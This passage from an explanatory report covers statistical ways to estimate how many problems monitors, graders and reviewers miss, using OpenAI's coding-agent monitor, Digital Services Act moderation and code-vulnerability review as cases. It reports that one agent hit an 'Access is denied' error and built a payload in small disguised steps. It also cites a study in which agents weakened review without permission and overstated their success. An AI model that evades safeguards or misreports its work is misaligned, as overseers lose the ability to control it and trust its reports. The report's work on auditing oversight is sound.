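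An error that all the graders share can only be revealed by an outside check, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the graders share an error c and a human reviewer misjudges quality by an independent amount η. The graders then appear to share an error of c − η, whose variance is Var(c) + Var(η), so the reviewer's inconsistency looks like a fault in the graders. If a second person judges the same answers and the two people's errors, η₁ and η₂, are independent, the covariance between c − η₁ and c − η₂ is Var(c), which removes the reviewers' inconsistency from the estimate.

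*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tried to formally guarantee a limit on the graders' errors using 80 pairs of answers to the mathematics questions. The typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for uncertainty was about 0.61, which made the guarantee too loose to be useful. A useful guarantee would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs.

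## OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents, and how to estimate what was missed

OpenAI uses a language model to review almost every session of the coding agents that work inside the company, and people look only at the sessions it flags. OpenAI has reported how many serious alerts the system raised, but it cannot yet say what share of the problems the system caught. To find out, people would have to check sessions that raised no alert, and a very large number of them when problems are rare.

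### What the monitor flagged

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision. OpenAI's internal agents can reach some of the company's own systems and read the code behind its safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results. It assigns each session a category and a severity level, and suspicious cases go to staff.

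In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the system had covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as sustained scheming. About 1,000 sessions raised a moderate alert, many because OpenAI staff were provoking bad behaviour to test the system. The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported through other channels, and some that nobody had reported.

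If the total was 20 million sessions, only one in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic, and the rest came mostly from unusual or local setups. That remainder could be up to 20,000 sessions, or 20 times the number of moderate alerts.

The alerts were useful. After an "Access is denied" error, one agent tried to disguise suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

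### Why employee reports do not give a recall figure

Even if a monitor flagged every problem that employees reported, its recall may be below 100%. The reports would give a fair estimate of recall if they were a large random sample of all problems, but employees report what they notice, and problems that are obvious to them are probably also easy for the monitor to detect.

Suppose there were 200 problem sessions, 50 of them obvious and 150 subtle. The monitor flags all 50 obvious ones and 30 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Employees report 20 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The monitor has flagged every session that employees reported, although it missed 60% of the problem sessions.

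Users do overlook problems. OpenAI says that AI judges reviewing conversations with its models found some faults that were apparently imperceptible to the people involved. The number of reports also matters. Even if employees had reported ten problems at random and the monitor had flagged all ten, its recall could still be as low as 74%, because a monitor with that recall has a 5% chance of catching all ten.

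Labels from fact-checking agencies had the same weakness in the study of Brazilian WhatsApp images, because they covered only images that someone had chosen to check. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

Planted problems give only a limited estimate of recall. In one OpenAI test, the monitor performed perfectly against an agent trying to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that the test is in several ways easier for the monitor than real use. Later in 2026, OpenAI replayed situations in which an internal model had misbehaved and reported that new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only low-severity cases, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026). Such a replay measures recall only on the kinds of problem OpenAI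 already knew about.

OpenAI now monitors some of its customers' agents too. Its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, but gives no rates for either.

Another study suggests that the number of problems found depends heavily on how a problem is defined. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. At a rate of 1.9%, 20 million sessions would include 380,000 with a severe case. The comparison with OpenAI's 1,000 alerts is very loose, because the agents, tasks and definitions differ. For example, the study could classify merging code into a project's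 main version without review as severe.

The true rates in that study may be higher still, because the researchers worked mainly to remove false alarms, using a second model to argue against each severe verdict. They also compared the judge with a small set of sessions that people had labelled. But at a rate of about 2%, even 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, far too few to show how many the judge misses.

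### Random checks below the cutoff

The direct way to learn what a ranking missed is to draw items by lot from below the cutoff and inspect them. Suppose reviewers draw 300 of a million uninspected outputs and find no errors. If a share p of the million were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 right ones would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the uninspected outputs are wrong, which could still mean about 10,000 errors in a million outputs.

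If none of the checks finds an error, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks. The table shows what this limit implies for recall if reviewers have already found 500 errors above the cutoff.

| Random checks without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that could remain in a million | Lowest recall this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 33% |
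| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 83% |

After 300 checks, recall could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. With 20 million agent sessions instead of a million outputs, the same 300 checks could not rule out 200,000 missed problems.

When the random checks do find errors, reviewers can scale up the count to estimate how many they missed. In the example of 1,000 outputs, reviewers inspected 200 and found 18 errors. Suppose they then check a random 100 of the other 800 and find two errors. Each checked output represents eight of the 800, so the estimate is 16 missed errors and a recall of 18 out of 34, or 53%. The 95% interval for missed errors is 3 to 53, which gives a range of 25% to 86% for recall.

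Reviewers can give some items a higher chance of being checked than others, as long as they know each item's chance and weight each error they find by 1 divided by that chance. Suppose the 200 outputs just below the cutoff contain eight errors and each has a 50% chance of being checked, while the remaining 600 contain four errors and each has a 5% chance. Reviewers would make about 130 checks and typically find four errors in the first group and none in the second. Applying the raw error rate of 4 out of 130 to all 800 outputs would give about 25 missed errors, which is far too many because the checks favoured suspect outputs. The weighted estimate is 4 / 0.5 = 8.

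The weighted estimate averages 12, the true number, over many draws. But a single find in the second group would add 1 / 0.05 = 20 and raise the estimate from 8 to 28. The estimate is unstable when some outputs have a very low chance of selection, and no estimate is possible when some have no chance at all.

When reviewers follow a fixed ranking, items below the cutoff have no chance of being checked. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give bounds for what partial checks establish without random selection. In the example, these bounds put the model's accuracy between 18.2% and 98.2%, because 182 outputs are known to be right, 18 are known to be wrong, and 800 could be either. Random checks narrow this range and offer some protection against people who hide errors below the cutoff.

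### Rare violations under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automatic moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that companies should report precision and recall, because a poor filter can still have high accuracy.

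They demonstrated this with about 1.7 million comments from news websites, 5.9% of which people had labelled toxic. A simple filter removed every comment that contained one of ten telltale words. It classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have classified 94% correctly.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate from a random sample of removed posts. Multiplying it by the number of removals gives the number of violations caught. Recall also requires the number of violations missed, and those are scattered among all the posts that remain visible. Let p be the share of visible posts that break the rules, and d the acceptable margin of error as a fraction of p. With 95% confidence, the number of random posts that people must label is about

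n = (1.96 / d)² × (1 − p) / p.

| Share of visible posts that break the rules | Labels for a margin of ±20% | Labels for a margin of ±10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 | 6,127 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |

Measuring the rate of rare violations to within 20% takes a random sample that contains about 96 of them, so halving the rate doubles the number of checks needed. If OpenAI's agents had unflagged problems in one session out of 20,000, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 1.9 million random checks. A company can do fewer checks if it settles for an upper limit on the number of missed problems.

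The same margin of error matters less when a system catches most violations. For the filter with ten words, an error of 20% in the share of missed violations puts recall between 29% and 38%. If a better filter had caught 900 violations and missed 100, the same error would put its recall between 88% and 92%.

Wei and colleagues also estimated what share of personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities. They had no complete record of the removed comments, so they assumed that every removed comment was an attack, which makes their figures upper limits. Moderators of a politics forum removed at most about 10% of attacks. The upper limit for a legal advice forum was 84%, but moderators there removed almost 8% of all comments, many of them for being off topic, so the true share may be much lower.

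### Estimating errors and finding them

Wei and colleagues use stratified sampling to reduce the number of labels needed. A classifier sorts the unremoved comments into groups by how likely they are to break the rules. People label a random sample from each group, and the overall estimate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because people assign every label.

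The best number of checks for a group is proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of items in the group and p is the share that are wrong. The square root is the standard deviation of a single check's result. It is small when nearly every item in the group is right, since one more check there reveals little.

Suppose 10,000 outputs lie below the cutoff. A suspect group of 1,000 contains 100 errors, and the other 9,000 contain 18. Reviewers have time for 500 checks.

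| Plan | Checks in the suspect group | Checks among the rest | Errors found on average | Typical error in the estimated total of 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspect first | 500 | 0 | 50 or more | no estimate for the rest |
| Best split for estimating | 214 | 286 | 22 | 30 |
| Simple random sample | 50 | 450 | 6 | 47 |

Reviewers who want to find errors should use all 500 checks on the suspect group, but estimating how many errors exist is best done with 286 of those checks on outputs that are almost certainly right. Reviewers will probably find at most one error in those 286, but without them they would learn nothing about nine tenths of the outputs. The suspicion score helps with both tasks. In this example, the best split for estimation needs fewer than half as many checks as a simple random sample for the same precision.

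Nobody knows the groups' error rates beforehand, so Wei and colleagues label a small pilot sample in each group and use it to plan the rest of the labeling. In their simulation with news comments, stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. On Reddit, the reduction was between 15% and 42%, although the classifier was trained on a different forum.

The saving may be small when most missed errors look harmless. Suppose 100,000 of OpenAI's 20 million sessions had raised minor suspicions. If 1,000 random checks of those sessions found no problems, the upper limit on missed problems among them would be about 300. If 2,000 random checks of the other 19.9 million also found none, the upper limit there would be about 30,000.

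### An audit of GPT-5.5

Auditors can also group a model's answers by its stated confidence. Choi and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with GPT-5.5, which answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and gave each answer a probability of being correct. Every question had a known answer, so they could simulate 5,000 audits of each kind and compare the results with GPT-5.5's true accuracy of 80.54%.

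With 200 labels per audit, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence group got the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when the number was proportional to the group's size. GPT-5.5's answers were concentrated in a few confidence levels, so an equal split put too many labels in groups that hardly affected the total. A split based on the groups' true variability, which a real auditor would not know, did only slightly better, at 2.41 points.

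A simple random sample of 200, which ignores confidence, would also have worked fairly well, with a typical error of about 2.8 points by the usual formula. Dividing the labels equally among confidence groups was therefore worse than not using confidence, but dividing them in proportion saved roughly a fifth of the labels. The benefit might be larger for a model whose confidence separates right from wrong answers more sharply.

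Choi and colleagues also asked when a second language model can replace some of the human checks. If the second model accepts a share s of the right answers and a share a of the wrong ones, and it accepts a share q of all answers, the true accuracy is

(q − a) / (s − a).

On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that combines text with images, GPT-5.5 as a judge had s = 0.844 and a = 0.402. If it accepted 70% of a model's answers, that model's accuracy would be (0.70 − 0.402) / 0.442, or 67%. Because the formula divides by 0.442, any error in the measured acceptance rate more than doubles in the accuracy estimate.

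People still have to label answers to measure s and a, and this usually took more labels than the judge saved. Among 56 pairs of a judge and a judged model on MMLU-Pro, only six needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit, even under idealised assumptions. None did on MMMU-Pro. Even a judge that is right most of the time can be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro correctly, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 80.5% of the time, because that is how often GPT-5.5 was right.

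A monitor that reads agent sessions is a judge of this kind. To adjust the monitor's count for the problems it misses, a company needs a representative set of real problems, including ones that no monitor flagged. Such a set is hard to obtain for the same reason that recall is hard to measure.

### Audits that can stop at any time

Auditors often check their results as they go and stop when the answer seems clear. This invalidates an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. If they check five times at equally spaced points, a 5% risk of a false conclusion grows to about 14%, because each check is another chance to reach one.

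Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, propose a method that allows this. Several inexpensive language models judge each item as it arrives. From these judgements and earlier human labels, the method predicts how uncertain the human label is. It gives uncertain items a higher chance of a human check, but no item's chance falls below a fixed minimum. It weights each human label by 1 divided by its chance of selection and uses the models' judgements to reduce the remaining noise. It produces a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so auditors can stop whenever they like.

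In November 2026, Gao and colleagues reported a test on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI responses. They estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same response as people about 62% of the time. Their method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method.

Being able to stop at any time requires more labels. An auditor who fixed the sample size beforehand could get an interval of the same width from about 360 random labels. The method therefore suits auditors who don't know in advance how many labels they will need, or who want to monitor a system continuously.

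The simulations also compared ways to choose which items people check. Choosing items on which the language models were undecided did about as well as choosing at random. Choosing items on which they disagreed did clearly worse, although disagreement can be a very good way to find errors, as it was for Liu's competition mathematics questions. One likely reason is that items on which the models agree are then unlikely to be checked, so any unexpected result among them gets a large weight and shifts the estimate a lot. The method's own rule needed 10% fewer labels than checking at random.

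In another simulation, all the models gave misleading judgements on the same 8% of items. The intervals still contained the true value as often as they should, because their validity depends on the random human checks, not the models. Human labels on a random sample of items can therefore show how common shared errors are.

The guarantee assumes that human labels are correct and that items keep coming from the same source. A company that changes its model or instructions partway through breaks the second assumption. Gao and colleagues tested the method on quantities between 50% and 62%, so the savings may be quite different for errors that occur once in thousands of outputs.

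### Stopping at a target recall

Some reviewers have no fixed budget and want to continue until they have found, say, 95% of the errors, so they need a running estimate of how many remain. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (Yu, Theisen and colleagues, 2018) describes HARMLESS, a tool built for this purpose and tested on the code of the Firefox web browser. Of 28,750 files, 271 were known to contain a security flaw, a base rate of 0.9%.

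HARMLESS ranks the files, simulated reviewers inspect the next 100, and the tool retrains its classifier on the results before ranking the rest again. When the reviewers made no mistakes, this process found 80% of the flawed files after about 10% of all files had been inspected, 95% after 20% and 99% after 34%. Going from 95% to 99% meant inspecting about 4,000 more files to find roughly 11 more flawed ones.

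These figures show when the tool reached each level, but a real reviewer would not know when that happened. HARMLESS therefore estimates the total number of flawed files. It fits a curve that converts each file's score into a probability of being flawed, adds up the probabilities for the uninspected files, and provisionally marks that many of them as flawed. It then refits the curve and repeats these steps until the total stops changing. Reviewers stop when they have found 95% of the estimated total.

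The target was 95% recall. Across different kinds of flaw, the tool typically stopped the review after reviewers had inspected 30% of the files and found 97% of the flaws. It slightly overestimated how many flaws remained, so reviewers inspected about 3,000 more files than necessary.

Yu and colleagues also tested a version that used records of which files had crashed, which slightly improved the ranking. But when this version searched for all kinds of flaw with a target of 95% recall, it stopped at 70% after covering only 8% of the files, because its classifier underestimated how many flaws remained. Reviewers relying on it would have had no sign that the search had missed its target.

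Random checks could have exposed this. At 70% recall, about 81 flawed files remained among 26,450, so a random check of 300 files would have had a 60% chance of including at least one flawed file. If recall had been 95%, the chance would have been only 11%. Finding one would have been a good reason to continue, though not proof that the estimate was wrong.

All these recall figures count only flaws that people had discovered by November 2017.

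### Reviewers who miss errors

An estimate of missed errors usually covers only items that nobody inspected, but reviewers also overlook errors in items they do inspect. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that people inspecting code miss 47% of its defects on average. In their own simulation, making reviewers miss half of the flawed files lowered recall from 96% to 48%. The simulated reviewers inspected about as many files as before, so the rule for when to stop reviewing did not compensate for the missed flaws.

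Second inspections catch some of the flaws that the first reviewers missed. HARMLESS sends a file to another reviewer if the first marked it as safe but the HARMLESS classifier flags it as suspicious. The table gives typical results when every reviewer misses half of the flaws. Effort is the number of inspections, including repeats, as a share of all the files.

| Second inspections | Recall | Effort |
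|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 29% |
| The most suspicious files, by one more reviewer | 71% | 39% |
| All files marked safe, by one more reviewer | 72% | 54% |
| The most suspicious files, by up to two more reviewers | 83% | 51% |

Yu and colleagues report that checking half of the inspected files again covers 96% of the missed flaws, meaning that those files contained 96% of them. The second reviewers missed half of these, so they found only about 48% of the flaws that the first reviewers had missed.

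In the simulation, every flaw was equally easy to miss and reviewers made independent mistakes. Real reviewers are likely to miss the same difficult flaws, so a second inspection by someone with similar training would probably recover fewer missed flaws than it did in the simulation.

Reviewers' mistakes affect random checks too. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, 300 checks that find no errors limit the error rate to about 2% instead of 1%, so a million outputs could contain about 20,000 errors. A company can measure how often its reviewers overlook errors by planting known ones among the items they check. OpenAI could do something similar with its tests in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour, by reporting how many attempts raised an alert and how many of those alerts the human reviewers judged correctly. The results would apply to real problems only to the extent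 that the planted ones are equally hard to recognise.
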